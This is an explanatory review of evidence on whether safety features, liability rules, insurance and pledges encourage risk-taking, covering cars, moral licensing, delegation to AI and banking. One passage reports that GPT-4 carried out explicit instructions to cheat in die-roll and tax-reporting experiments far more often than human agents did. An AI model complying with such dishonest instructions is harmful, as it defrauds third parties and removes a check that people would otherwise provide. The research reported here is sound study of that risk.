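The best recent evidence on crashes concerns driver-assistance features, such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) covers every car registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018, including the great majority that never crashed. It finds that the features cut the risk of an accident by 11% to 14% and the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by about a third. The effect on fatal crashes between vehicles was small and uncertain.

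Maheshri and colleagues avoided the main problem with police reports by comparing very similar cars with and without the features. They could do this because carmakers introduced the features at different times on different versions of the same model. The most expensive version of one Acura got them in 2015, the middle version in 2018 and the cheapest not at all during the study. Drivers were free to respond by taking more risk, so the 11% to 14% already includes any offset. Maheshri and colleagues also checked whether safer drivers were choosing the better-equipped versions, and found no sign of it.

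This is good news for features that step in when a driver makes a mistake, but it is weaker evidence about systems that take over the steering for an hour at a time. Emergency braking gives drivers little chance to relax because they don't notice it until it is needed. Mueller and colleagues warn against assuming that partial automation, which they class as a convenience, brings the same benefits.

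More recently, American road deaths fell by 6.7% in 2025, to an estimated 36,640, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), which also reports growing evidence that safety technology reduces insurance claims. The fall is encouraging, but it can't settle whether protected drivers take more risk, because many other things affect a national total, from drink-driving to the weather.

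Driverless cars have no driver to become distracted. In December 2024, the robotaxi company Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re released a study comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. A company has less control over what counts as a claim than over what counts as a crash in its own data. But Waymo helped to write the study, and it chooses where its cars operate. The results also don't apply to a Tesla whose driver is supposed to be supervising.

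### Do other drivers take advantage?

Robotaxi passengers aren't driving, but the drivers around them can become more reckless. For example, a driver who knows that an automated car will always brake may cut in front of it. Di, Chen and Talley (2020) built a mathematical game to study this in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*.

The game has three players. A lawmaker sets the liability rule. A manufacturer then decides how good its cars' sensors should be, which fixes how careful the cars are. Human drivers see this and choose their own care level, weighing the effort against their share of the cost of a crash. When a human hits an automated car, the human's share is

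**(k / human's care) ÷ (k / human's care + 1 / car's care)**

where *k* is how strict the law is with humans compared with automated cars. Suppose the car is twice as careful as the human. If *k* = 1, the human pays two-thirds of the loss. If the law is much stricter with humans, at *k* = 5, the human pays 91%, and if it is much more lenient, at *k* = 0.2, only 29%.

Di and colleagues first held *k* at 1 and gradually added automated cars to the roads. Until about 70% of cars were automated, the manufacturer kept making its cars more careful because they were involved in more of the crashes. Human drivers responded by taking less care around automated cars than around other humans. Di and colleagues call this moral hazard, but much of it is risk compensation, since the humans are reacting to a safer road. The total crash rate still fell, because the safer cars more than made up for the worse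 human driving.

A strict rule can keep humans careful. In the simulations, human drivers took more care at *k* = 5 than under the rule that was best for society, and very little at *k* = 0.2. The best rule was the one that minimised the combined cost of crashes and precautions. Because precautions are cheaper for a machine, the best *k* was above 1 while most cars were human-driven, and below 1 once most were automated. Compared with treating human drivers and machines alike, this lowered the total cost slightly, but crashes were slightly more common in the early period, and humans became even less careful in the later one.

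These results come from formulas that Di and colleagues chose, not from observed driving. The game also has only one manufacturer, no insurance, and drivers who always know when they have met an automated car. Its most useful lesson is that crashes can fall even when human drivers take less care. A regulator that saw people cutting in front of robotaxis would need to count crashes before concluding that the robotaxis had made the roads more dangerous.

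### Who pays now

Insurers, manufacturers, governments and juries are already deciding who pays when automated cars crash. Some of their arrangements reward safer driving, but others mostly reward people for letting the car drive itself.

In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced a rate about 50% lower for miles driven by Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which the driver still had to supervise. Such a discount encourages automation whether or not the driver supervises well. The following invented figures illustrate the problem.

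| Type of mile | Expected claims | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Driven by hand | 8 cents | 10 cents |
| Automated, driver watching the road | 3 cents | 5 cents |
| Automated, driver on the phone | 7 cents | 5 cents |

The driver saves 5 cents by switching on the system, whether or not they watch the road. The insurer loses money on distracted drivers, so it has a reason to identify them and charge them more. Even a flat discount might reduce crashes if it gets people to use the system for miles they would otherwise drive by hand. But part of the lower risk may come from where people use the system. If they mostly turn it on where driving is easy, the discount rewards them for lower risk that the software did not cause.

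**Manufacturers that accept liability.** Volvo promised in 2015 to accept full liability for its cars whenever they were driving themselves. Mercedes-Benz has said it will take responsibility for crashes caused by its Drive Pilot system if the driver uses it as intended. A manufacturer that pays for every crash has a reason to make each mile safer and to switch the system off where it cannot drive safely. A robotaxi company has much the same incentive, because it earns a fare for each mile and pays for the crashes.

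The evidence from small aircraft suggests that such promises could make customers less careful. How much this matters depends on how much the customer still has to do. It hardly matters in a robotaxi, since the passenger controls nothing. It matters more in a car that needs constant supervision, where the driver may be the main protection against the system's mistakes. Mercedes's system lies in between, since drivers may look away but must take over when the car alerts them. A promise that covers only proper use leaves them some incentive to be careful.

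Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a car as self-driving only if it is at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. A company is responsible for how the car drives, and the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives while the system is on. The government planned to have the full scheme in place in 2027. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer pays the victims first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

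This rewards safety more directly than a discount does, because a company with dangerous cars could lose its authorisation as well as having to repay insurers. Drivers' immunity will probably also encourage people to use automation more. That is reasonable if the safety standard is real, since the extra automated miles would be at least as safe as a good driver's. But the standard applies to how each car drives and doesn't limit how many more miles people travel.

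In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in Florida. The driver was using Autopilot and had reached down for a dropped phone when the car hit a couple beside the road, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The jury put two-thirds of the blame on the driver and a third on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the other $200 million was punitive damages. The company said it would appeal. In 2023 a California jury had cleared Autopilot in another fatal crash.

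A verdict like this makes poor supervision expensive for the manufacturer, which can respond with better monitoring or more honest advertising, but it doesn't reward automated miles as such. Dividing the blame also leaves drivers with a reason to watch the road, unlike a rule that makes the manufacturer pay for everything. But the model in Helland and Tabarrok's working paper shows that simply splitting a loss gives both sides too little incentive to take precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit. Many drivers would also be unable to pay two-thirds of $129 million.

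### What would settle the question

Most of the missing data already exist in the records of cars and insurance companies. Researchers would need the miles driven with the system on and off, the type of road, the software version, where the driver was looking, and every claim, including those by pedestrians and people in other cars. Maheshri and Winston expect such records to help because they cover ordinary driving as well as crashes.

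An insurer could test whether discounts for automated driving make drivers less careful by randomly assigning customers to three groups. The first would get a discount for automated miles, the second would get the same average discount for automated miles driven with their eyes on the road, and the third would get no discount. If the first group used the system more but had more claims per automated mile than the second, the discount would be encouraging automation at the expense of care. The insurer should also compare total claims across all three groups, since people might drive more when each mile is cheaper.

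The small-aircraft study could be repeated with cars. If a manufacturer promised to pay for crashes only during a car's first eight years, researchers could compare cars of the same model, running the same software, just before and after the promise expired. If drivers paid more attention once it expired, that would be evidence of moral hazard. To detect risk compensation, researchers could study a software update that improves the system while the insurance and the promise stay the same, and measure how much of the improvement is lost because drivers pay less attention.

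## Moral licensing: do good deeds and commitments excuse later risk?

The drivers and pilots in these studies responded to a safer machine or to a change in who paid for a crash. Moral licensing could occur without either, because a good deed or commitment would itself seem to excuse taking more risk later.

Monin and Miller's *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice* (2001) made moral licensing famous. In one experiment, participants who first had the chance to disagree with blatantly sexist statements were later more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. In another, people who had been able to choose a woman or an African American for one job were more likely to reject a member of the same group for the next.

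### Credit in whose eyes?

One explanation is that a good deed earns people credit in their own eyes. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, give the example of a personnel manager who has just objected to racist statements. If he then prefers a White applicant to an equally qualified Black one, he can still think of himself as unprejudiced, even if nobody heard him object.

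Another explanation is that the deed earns credit with other people. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, suggest that keeping a good reputation takes less effort than building one. Someone who has already impressed an audience can behave slightly worse and still be well thought of. Rotella and colleagues expect only small lapses, and don't think people will steal a car after giving to charity. This explanation resembles legitimation, since both depend on what other people will tolerate. But legitimation changes how the audience sees a practice, while here the person who did the good deed becomes less careful.

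Monin and Miller's third experiment supported the first explanation. Participants who had shown they were not prejudiced were more willing to voice a politically incorrect opinion, even when their audience did not know what they had done earlier.

A long tradition of research predicts the opposite. People like to act consistently, so an executive who has signed a safety pledge should become stricter. Charities rely on this when they ask for a small favour before a large one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door technique. In one study, people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were then more likely to sign up to give blood.

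Mullen and Monin's *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016) tries to reconcile the two predictions. It concludes that people tend to stay consistent when they think about how a good deed reflects their values, and tend towards licensing when they think concretely about what they have done. Other research suggests that costly good deeds lead to consistency and free ones to licensing. If so, a company's pledge is more worrying when it costs the company nothing. But in *Moral Licensing*, a talk on their attempt to repeat many of the experiments, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues say that the conditions for each effect are not well understood.

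### How large is the effect?

Researchers compare the average behaviour of people who first did a good deed with that of people who did not, then divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. They call the result *d*, or *g* after a small correction. If the standard deviation of donations is $10, an effect of 0.31 means people gave $3.10 less on average after a good deed.

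Blanken and colleagues pooled 91 studies in 2015 and found an average moral licensing effect of *d* = 0.31. With typical bell-shaped data, a person picked at random from the good-deed group would behave worse than one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

This average was probably too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Kuper and Bott went back to the data behind a larger review. They removed duplicates and fixed some errors, including an effect of about 0.5 that had gone in as more than 3. That left 76 results with an average of 0.27. They then corrected for publication bias in two ways:

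- The first method uses the fact that small, imprecise studies tended to report bigger effects. It follows this trend to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, and gives −0.05.
- The second method estimates how likely studies without a significant result are to be published, and allows for the missing ones. It gives 0.18.

The first method sometimes underestimates a real effect. The second may have overestimated this one, because it assumed that only clearly significant results were more likely to be published. When Kuper and Bott assumed that near misses were too, the estimate dropped to about 0.05 or less, though they had not planned that check in advance. Effects between 0.06 and 0.16 fall within both methods' margins of error. A project that repeated one of Monin and Miller's experiments at many sites, with 3,134 people, found an effect of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the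 original. The true average effect is therefore probably small and could be zero.

### Does it matter who is watching?

Rotella and colleagues tested whether the average moral licensing effect differed between people who were being watched and people who weren't. They pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and had two coders rate how closely the participants were observed. Participants who were alone or online counted as unobserved, and those who gave their answers directly to the experimenter counted as observed. After correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 for observed participants and −0.01 for unobserved ones.

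| Estimate | Effect size | How often the person with the good deed behaves worse |
|---|---|---|
| Blanken and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.31 | 59% |
| Kuper and Bott, first correction | −0.05 | 49% |
| Kuper and Bott, second correction | 0.18 | 55% |
| Rotella and colleagues, observed | 0.51 | 64% |
| Rotella and colleagues, unobserved | −0.01 | 50% |

The observed condition resembles a public commitment, such as an AI developer's published safety policy, because other people learn of the good deed and think better of whoever did it. If licensing depends on reputation, a pledge on a company's website is more likely to cause it than one the company keeps private.

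Company pledges only partly resemble the good deeds in experiments, because an experimenter usually sees both the good deed and the next act, while the public sees a company's pledge but not most of its later safety decisions. The reputation explanation mainly predicts lapses that the audience will see and forgive, such as a safety report slightly thinner than the last, and gives no particular reason to expect secret ones.

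The figure of 0.51 also rests on only 11 results from 546 people, and its margin of error runs from 0 to 0.79. In experiments where other people were in the room but not directly watching, the corrected effect was about zero, so the effect depends on an audience that is paying attention. The experiments were not randomly assigned to be observed or unobserved, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Rotella and colleagues tested several possible differences, including whether the study was online and whether it had been published, and observation still mattered.

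### Attempts to repeat the experiments

Large recent replications have mostly failed. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated Monin and Miller's hiring experiment online with 932 Americans. The effect was close to zero when the applicants differed in ethnicity, and it reversed, to between −0.38 and −0.50, when they differed in gender. *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect* (Chambers, 2024) called this "a resounding non-replication". A reviewer, Štěpán Bahník, wondered whether the first choice had changed its meaning. Twenty years ago people may have felt they were choosing a Black or female applicant despite their race or sex, and now they may feel they are doing so because of it.

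Donnelly and colleagues took a broader approach by drawing studies at random from the literature. Each of 22 doctoral students repeated one study online with 2.5 times the original number of participants. Some studies had tested more than one prediction, so the replications covered 25 findings.

| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
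| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

Random selection makes this a fair sample of the experiments that can run online, and the result counts against the idea that people license themselves in private. It is much weaker evidence about reputation, because the participants had no audience. Rotella and colleagues think that the move to online research explains many of the failures. That is plausible, but it makes their theory hard to refute with online experiments, which are the cheapest kind. A large in-person study that randomly assigned people to be watched or left alone would be a much better test.

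A pledge may also affect different kinds of behaviour differently. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, pooled 217 results from 31,242 people, including the foot-in-the-door studies that earlier reviews had left out. Licensing was reliable only in studies that measured bad behaviour, such as cheating (an effect of 0.25). Consistency was reliable only in foot-in-the-door studies with requests for good causes (0.44). A company that has signed one pledge might therefore be easier to persuade to sign a second, but also slightly more willing to cut corners.

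*Licence to Kill?* (Bryant and Hancox, 2022), the closest experiment to a pledge, found that signing a petition to reduce meat consumption did not make people less willing to promise to avoid meat themselves. This offers only limited reassurance, because a promise is easy to make and the study did not measure what people went on to eat.

### When the accountability mechanism is the cause

In most licensing experiments, the good deed is unrelated to accountability. In a few other well-known studies, a penalty, a disclosure rule or a company's charity seems to have made behaviour worse.

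In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied parents who collected their children late from day care, so that a teacher had to stay behind. The study covered ten private centres in Haifa, Israel, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *A Fine Is A Price*. After recording late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six centres and left the other four unchanged. Lateness rose significantly at those six and did not fall when the fine ended.

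*Is a Fine Still a Price?* sets out the usual explanation, that the fine turned extra care into something parents could buy and so displaced their feeling that they ought to be on time. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents had been unsure how the centre would react to repeated lateness, and learned from the fine that the reaction was not so bad.

Neither explanation involves moral licensing, because the parents had done nothing good and were simply paying for permission. Under Shavell's account of strict liability, that need not be a problem. If the fine covers the full cost of keeping a teacher late, parents who still come late value the extra time at more than that cost. The danger is a penalty too small to cover the harm but large enough to remove the guilt. A modest fixed fine for AI incidents could have this effect, while damages that grow with the harm are less likely to.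 The study is also small for one with more than 2,000 citations, since only six centres had the fine.

**Disclosing a conflict of interest.** In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only from a distance. Advisers who had a closer look sent them suggestions, and some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When the advisers' conflict of interest was disclosed, their suggestions became more biased, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

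Moral licensing may explain the result, if the advisers felt entitled to exaggerate because they had given fair warning. Or they may have expected people to discount their advice and exaggerated to compensate. The experiment also gave them no way to avoid the conflict of interest. In later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who could decline the conflict did so more often if they would have to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore work better on companies that can still change what they do than on those that can only disclose.

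In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired more than 1,500 workers and told some of them about the employer's charity. The share who shirked their main duties was 24% higher among these workers, for example 31 in 100 instead of 25. According to the University of Chicago's business school, the donation went to UNICEF, and the workers who were told about it cheated more but did not do significantly worse work.

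This is one of the better pieces of evidence for moral licensing at work, because the workers were doing a real job and did not have to imagine a good deed. But they were temporary staff doing tedious tasks. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018) surveyed full-time American workers and found that an employer's good works made people say they were less likely to lie to it, apparently because they would feel worse about doing so. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual shirking, but permanent staff may also behave differently from temporary staff, since they have more of a relationship with their employer to protect.

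People can also excuse a lie because the lie itself benefits a charity. In *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (Mokos, Fedor and colleagues, 2026), participants rolled a die in private and reported the number. They could win money only if the reported number matched their partner's, which they had already seen. Honest players would expect about 3.3 matches in 20 rounds. Without a charity, the typical player reported 3 matches. When a win also produced a donation at no cost to the player, this rose to 4 with an honest partner and 5 with a dishonest one, but only the increase with a dishonest partner was clearly more than chance.

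Here the donation depended on the lie, so it gave the players a better reason to cheat rather than moral credit they had already earned. A manager who believes that rushing a medical product will save lives has a similar reason to take risks, whether or not the company has ever made a safety pledge.

### Handing the choice to AI

People may also behave worse when a machine acts for them. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in 2025. Participants saw a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. Some reported it themselves, and others had an AI system report it.

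| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By giving the AI an exact rule for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing examples for the AI to learn from | About half |
| By setting a goal between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

People cheated more the less explicitly they had to ask for a lie. They also cheated more when the researchers required them to use the AI, so dishonest people choosing to delegate cannot fully explain the result.

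In further studies, participants wrote instructions for either a person or a language model. When explicitly asked to cheat on the die roll, human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In a game about reporting income for tax, the rates were 26% and 61%. GPT-4 and the other models in these studies are old, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. But an employee may refuse an improper order, and a company that automates the job loses this check unless the model refuses too. Of the safeguards the researchers tried, an explicit instruction not to cheat in that task worked best.

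In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to divide between themselves and a stranger. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT, although this made the experiment take much longer, and they gave the stranger significantly less. The more generous types were more likely than selfish people to involve the AI, as were participants who thought it bore more of the responsibility.

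People also seem to like passing difficult choices to AI when they have nothing to gain financially. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, ran two experiments with 5,639 people in total. Participants chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. They could decide themselves or delegate the choice, to an AI in some groups and to another participant in others. In the first experiment, 17% delegated to the AI and 7% to a person. In the second, which used broader German and American samples, 28% delegated to the AI and 18% to a person.

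The second experiment also compared real donations with hypothetical ones. When the money was real, delegation to the AI rose from 26% to 30%, while delegation to a person fell from 21% to 16%. People who delegated felt less responsible, especially if they delegated to the AI. Participants who could delegate to the AI rated its moral abilities slightly higher when the donation was real, at 2.81 out of 5 compared with 2.63. Hüholt and Szech think people talk themselves into trusting the AI because it gives them an excuse to hand over the decision.

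That fits the ratings, but the difference is small, and participants who delegated to the AI more often gave a different reason. In the first experiment, 44% of them said the AI would make a better decision, and only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4% said the person would make a better decision and 44% mentioned handing over responsibility. Delegating was also not clearly wrong, because the AI had learned from the choices of participants who decided for themselves, and both charities save children's lives.

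These experiments are better evidence of shifted responsibility than of moral licensing, because the participants did not have to do anything good first. A person with a moral licence accepts that an act is her own but feels she has earned the right to do it, whereas a person who delegates feels that the act is partly somebody else's. If blame counts as one of the consequences of doing harm, this is closer to moral hazard, because part of the blame seems to fall on the AI.

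The two problems also have different remedies. Making a named person answer for a machine's instructions, as the SRA did with Garfield.Law, might stop people from using the machine to avoid responsibility, whereas abolishing safety pledges would not. Judging by the difference between setting rules and setting goals in the die-roll studies, an interface that makes users state exactly what they want may also help.

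### From volunteers to boards

Companies differ from the people in these experiments in ways that mostly make moral licensing less likely. Volunteers face a temptation a few minutes after doing a good deed, while a company may publish a safety policy a year before the release it applies to. Some research finds that recalling good deeds from the distant past leads people to act consistently with them. Also, if a company's policy team writes the pledge and its product team approves the release, the product team has earned little moral credit of its own. The workers in List and Momeni's study did respond to their employer's charity, but they had been told that their own work contributed to it.

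An effect of 0.15 in a game worth a few dollars could also disappear when a delay would cost millions. A company under that much pressure might release the product even if it had never made a pledge, in which case the pledge would excuse the decision without causing it.

Directors, however, make decisions in front of each other, and chief executives make promises in public. The evidence for moral licensing is strongest when other people are watching. A director who has just argued for a larger safety budget may find it easier to vote for an early launch at the same meeting, because nobody in the room will think her careless. Moral licensing is more plausible in these settings than as an effect of a company's general reputation for good works.

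Moral licensing is probably a minor cause of risky automation compared with moral hazard or commercial pressure. The evidence that it happens in private is poor, and the evidence that it happens in front of others is promising but thin. This evidence doesn't justify discouraging companies from making safety commitments, especially since some of the same research finds that commitments make people more consistent.

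### A field experiment on release decisions

A large company with many teams deploying AI could test for a licensing effect directly. It would randomly assign the managers who approve launches to three groups. The first would sign a general pledge to put safety first, which only the researchers would see. The second would sign the same pledge in front of colleagues and on the company's website. The third would sign nothing until the experiment was over. The pledge should not require any particular test, because managers might then do more testing simply to comply, which could hide the effect.

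For the next six months, the researchers would record how many known faults each manager accepted at launch. Independent engineers, who did not know which group a manager was in, would rate how serious the faults were. The three theories make different predictions:

| Theory | After a private pledge | After a public pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Credit in one's own eyes | More risk | More risk |
| Credit in the eyes of others | No change | More risk, mainly where colleagues can see the decision |
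| Consistency | Less risk | Less risk |

The experiment would need about 60 managers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.51, and about 700 per group to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.15. Few companies have that many managers, so an insurer or trade association might have to recruit them from several companies. Managers at the leading AI developers could take part, but there are too few of these developers to answer the question by themselves.

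The researchers would also need to protect customers. A separate reviewer could block any dangerous launch after the manager's decision was recorded. Managers who knew about the reviewer might be less careful, but this should affect all three groups equally, so the comparison between them would still be fair.

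## Finance: do backstops and required controls embolden firms?

Volunteers in an experiment have no shareholders, lenders or compliance department, so their choices may not show what a firm would do. Banks and trading firms provide better evidence, because they keep detailed records and governments have protected some of them but not others. Economists have studied deposit insurance especially closely. Under this backstop, a fund or a government repays depositors if their bank fails.

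Deposit insurance pays depositors, but it can also change how a bank invests their money. Suppose a bank has $10 million from its owners and $90 million from depositors. It can make safe loans, which bring in $104 million for certain, or risky loans, which bring in $120 million half the time and $80 million the other half. Ignoring ordinary interest, uninsured depositors who could see the risk would demand $100 million back in a good year to make up for getting only $80 million in a bad one.

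| Bank's choice | Owners' payoff, good year | Owners' payoff, bad year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe loans | $14 million | $14 million | $14 million |
| Risky loans, uninsured depositors | $20 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Risky loans, insured depositors | $30 million | $0 | $15 million |

Without insurance, the bank makes the safe loans. The risky loans bring in $4 million less on average, but with insurance the bank makes them anyway, because the insurer covers an average loss of $5 million. An insurer that charged $5 million more for risky lending would remove this incentive.

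But deposit insurance also prevents bank runs. A sound bank can fail if its depositors hear a rumour and all withdraw their money at once, and insured depositors have little reason to rush to withdraw. Banks could therefore fail less often even if they lend more recklessly.

### Comparing countries

Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2000), in *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?*, studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and concluded that formal deposit insurance tended to make banking systems less stable. The effect was stronger where coverage was generous, where the government ran the scheme, and where institutions were weak.

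One objection is that governments may introduce insurance because their banks are already in trouble. In later work, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache tried to allow for this by modelling which countries adopted it. Klüh (2005), in *Safety Net Design and Systemic Risk*, thought the problem remained because many countries had adopted insurance after a banking crisis, for example to restore depositors' confidence. He matched countries that had formal insurance with countries that seemed equally likely to adopt it but had not, and found that insurance had a moderate and, if anything, stabilising effect on crises.

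Klüh also points out that governments without a formal scheme often rescue depositors anyway, so studies like these mostly measure the effect of putting an implicit promise in writing. A written promise with a clear limit could even make large depositors more careful, if they had been expecting a full rescue.

In *The Spread of Deposit Insurance*, Calomiris and Chen (2018) looked for a reason to expand insurance that was unrelated to the state of a country's own banks. They used pressure from abroad, such as endorsements by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, European Union requirements, and the example of other countries. Where this pressure led to more generous insurance, banks lent out more of their assets and put more into mortgages, without borrowing less to offset the risk. Crises became more likely and more severe. This method deals with the objection better, as long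 as the pressure did not coincide with other changes that made banks riskier. Calomiris and Chen checked several such changes, including financial liberalisation and global capital flows, and their results changed little.

The effect also depends on the period studied. *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu, 2013) covers 4,109 banks in 96 countries. Banks with generous safety nets were riskier from 2004 to 2006, though good supervision reduced this effect. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, banks in countries with deposit insurance were safer. A study of only one period would have missed either the harm or the benefit of the insurance.

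### Insured and uninsured banks in the same towns

A cleaner comparison comes from the United States, where eight states passed laws between 1907 and 1917 to insure deposits at state-chartered banks. National banks, which had federal charters, operated in the same places, but the Supreme Court ruled that they could not join. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016) compares insured and uninsured banks in the same local economy. It also includes banks in neighbouring states without insurance, in case state banks everywhere were growing differently from national ones.

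The table shows the changes their model predicts by 1920, measured against national banks in places without insurance.

| Type of bank | Deposits | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| State banks without insurance, other states | −1.4% | +6.8% |
| National banks in states with insurance | −13.8% | −6.5% |
| Insured state banks | +15.6% | +25.2% |

In states with insurance, insured banks' deposits grew 29.4 percentage points more than national banks'. In states without it, state banks' deposits grew 1.4 points less than national banks'. Adjusting for that baseline gap gives an insurance effect of 30.8 points for deposits and, by the same calculation, 24.9 points for loans.

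Delays in two states also help show whether the insurance itself caused the growth of state banks. Nebraska and South Dakota passed their insurance laws in 1909, but the laws did not take effect until 1911 and 1916, respectively. If a local boom had caused both the laws and the growth, the growth should have started in 1909. The big jump in deposits came only once the insurance was active.

The insured banks became riskier as well as larger. Compared with the other banks, they cut their cash by 3.5% of assets and their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, by 2.6%. They kept capital close to the legal minimum, much as a firm under a negligence rule takes only the required care. The minimum was often too low to prevent failure. The schemes also charged each bank by size, with no extra charge for risky lending.

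Most of this happened where taking risks was profitable. Crop prices almost doubled between 1914 and 1919, and insured banks lent heavily to farmers who were expanding. Once Calomiris and Jaremski allowed for the size of the local crop boom, the remaining effect of insurance on deposits was 10.9 points, down from 30.8, and no longer clearly different from zero. This fits Trammell's second condition, that a safeguard increases risk most when fear of losses had kept people from doing something profitable.

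Depositors had been restraining the banks. At uninsured banks, they withdrew money if the bank had lent too much or foreclosed on a lot of property, and deposited more if it had more capital. At insured banks, they largely ignored these signs. Their money was still at risk, because the states had not guaranteed the insurance funds. When crop prices fell in the 1920s, every scheme suspended, and depositors lost money in all of them except the one in Texas.

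A smaller study by Aldunate, which Calomiris and Jaremski discuss, found that insured banks attracted more deposits but did not take more risk or fail more often. It compared three pairs of states one year before and one year after insurance began. Calomiris and Jaremski found that the effects generally grew over several years, so a study this short could easily have missed them. Their evidence is strong for small rural banks with a single office. Bank reports of the time did not record how risky individual loans were, but the later losses make it hard to believe the lending was sound.

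Larger banks may respond less to deposit insurance. *Deposit insurance adoption and bank risk taking* (2013) found that banks' ratio of capital to assets fell by around 15% after a country adopted insurance, for example from 10% to 8.5%. Large banks and those already heavily indebted did not respond. One possible reason is that large banks already expected a government rescue, so the formal scheme gave them little extra protection.

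### Directors and their lawyers' bills

Shareholders can discipline a company's directors by suing them, much as depositors can discipline a bank by withdrawing their money. Directors' and officers' liability insurance weakens the threat of a lawsuit because it pays for the directors' legal defence and most settlements. The company usually buys this insurance, so directors may be more willing to gamble with shareholders' money.

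Lin, Officer and Zou (2011), in *Directors' and officers' liability insurance and acquisition outcomes*, tested this on 709 takeovers by 278 Canadian companies from 2002 to 2008. The setting suited the test because Canada requires listed companies to disclose their cover, and takeovers are a common reason for shareholders to sue. The researchers measured how much the buyer's share price rose over the five days around the announcement, beyond what market movements would predict.

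| | Buyer without insurance | Buyer with insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Average extra rise in the buyer's shares | 1.42% | 0.32% |
| Average premium paid over the target's earlier share price | 22.9% | 47.6% |

For a company worth C$1 billion, the difference in the first row is C$11 million. The second row covers only about 160 deals, because many of the targets had no public share price. Lin and colleagues also found lower returns at companies with more cover, after allowing for the type of deal, the company's size and the quality of its managers.

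Bad managers may simply buy more insurance, so Lin and colleagues predicted each company's cover from what was normal in its industry, and the result held. This method works only if an industry's insurance habits have no other connection with how good its takeovers are, which is debatable. An industry where takeovers often go wrong will probably have more lawsuits, so its companies will want more insurance. Lin and colleagues also accept that uninsured directors may be too cautious and turn down worthwhile deals, and that their study cannot show whether the insurance is good or bad for a company overall.

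Other studies disagree about the net effect. In *Directors and officers liability insurance and the wealth effect of M&A announcements*, Nguyen, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied 278 Taiwanese takeovers from 2009 to 2020 and found the opposite result, with shareholders doing better when the buyer had a lot of cover. This may be because insurers monitor the companies they cover. In *Inherent Virtue or Inevitable Evil*, Fung and Yeh found that changes in cover had no net effect on the value of listed Canadian companies.

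Lenders seem to worry about directors' and officers' liability insurance. *Directors' and officers' liability insurance and loan spreads*, by Lin, Officer and colleagues, found that lenders charge higher interest to companies with more cover, and that the difference is smaller where someone monitors the managers. *On Lawsuits, Corporate Governance, and Directors' and Officers' Liability Insurance* (Gillan and Panasian, 2015) found that Canadian companies with more cover were more likely to be sued. Their managers may have behaved worse, but Parsons suggests that shareholders may also sue more readily when an insurer will pay. The evidence that insurance emboldens directors is therefore much weaker than the evidence on banks.

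### Cancelling a trade after the fact

Trading firms have had a more unusual backstop. American exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, can declare a trade made far from the market price "clearly erroneous" and cancel it. The industry publication Risk.net described the rules as a defence against "fat-finger" trades, where somebody types the wrong price or quantity.

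According to the exam-preparation company CertFuel, FINRA may cancel some off-exchange trades made during normal hours if the price is more than 10% from the reference price for shares up to $25, 5% for shares up to $50, or 3% for shares above $50.

The rule could make a firm less careful by reducing the loss it expects from mistakes. Suppose a firm's software has a 10% chance each year of buying 100,000 shares at $33 when they are worth $30. The mistake would cost $300,000, so the expected loss is $30,000 a year, and a check that prevents it is worth buying for $10,000. If the firm expects FINRA to cancel such trades 80% of the time, its expected loss falls to $6,000 and it no longer buys the check. The other $24,000 of expected loss falls on the sellers, who lose a sale they thought they had made.

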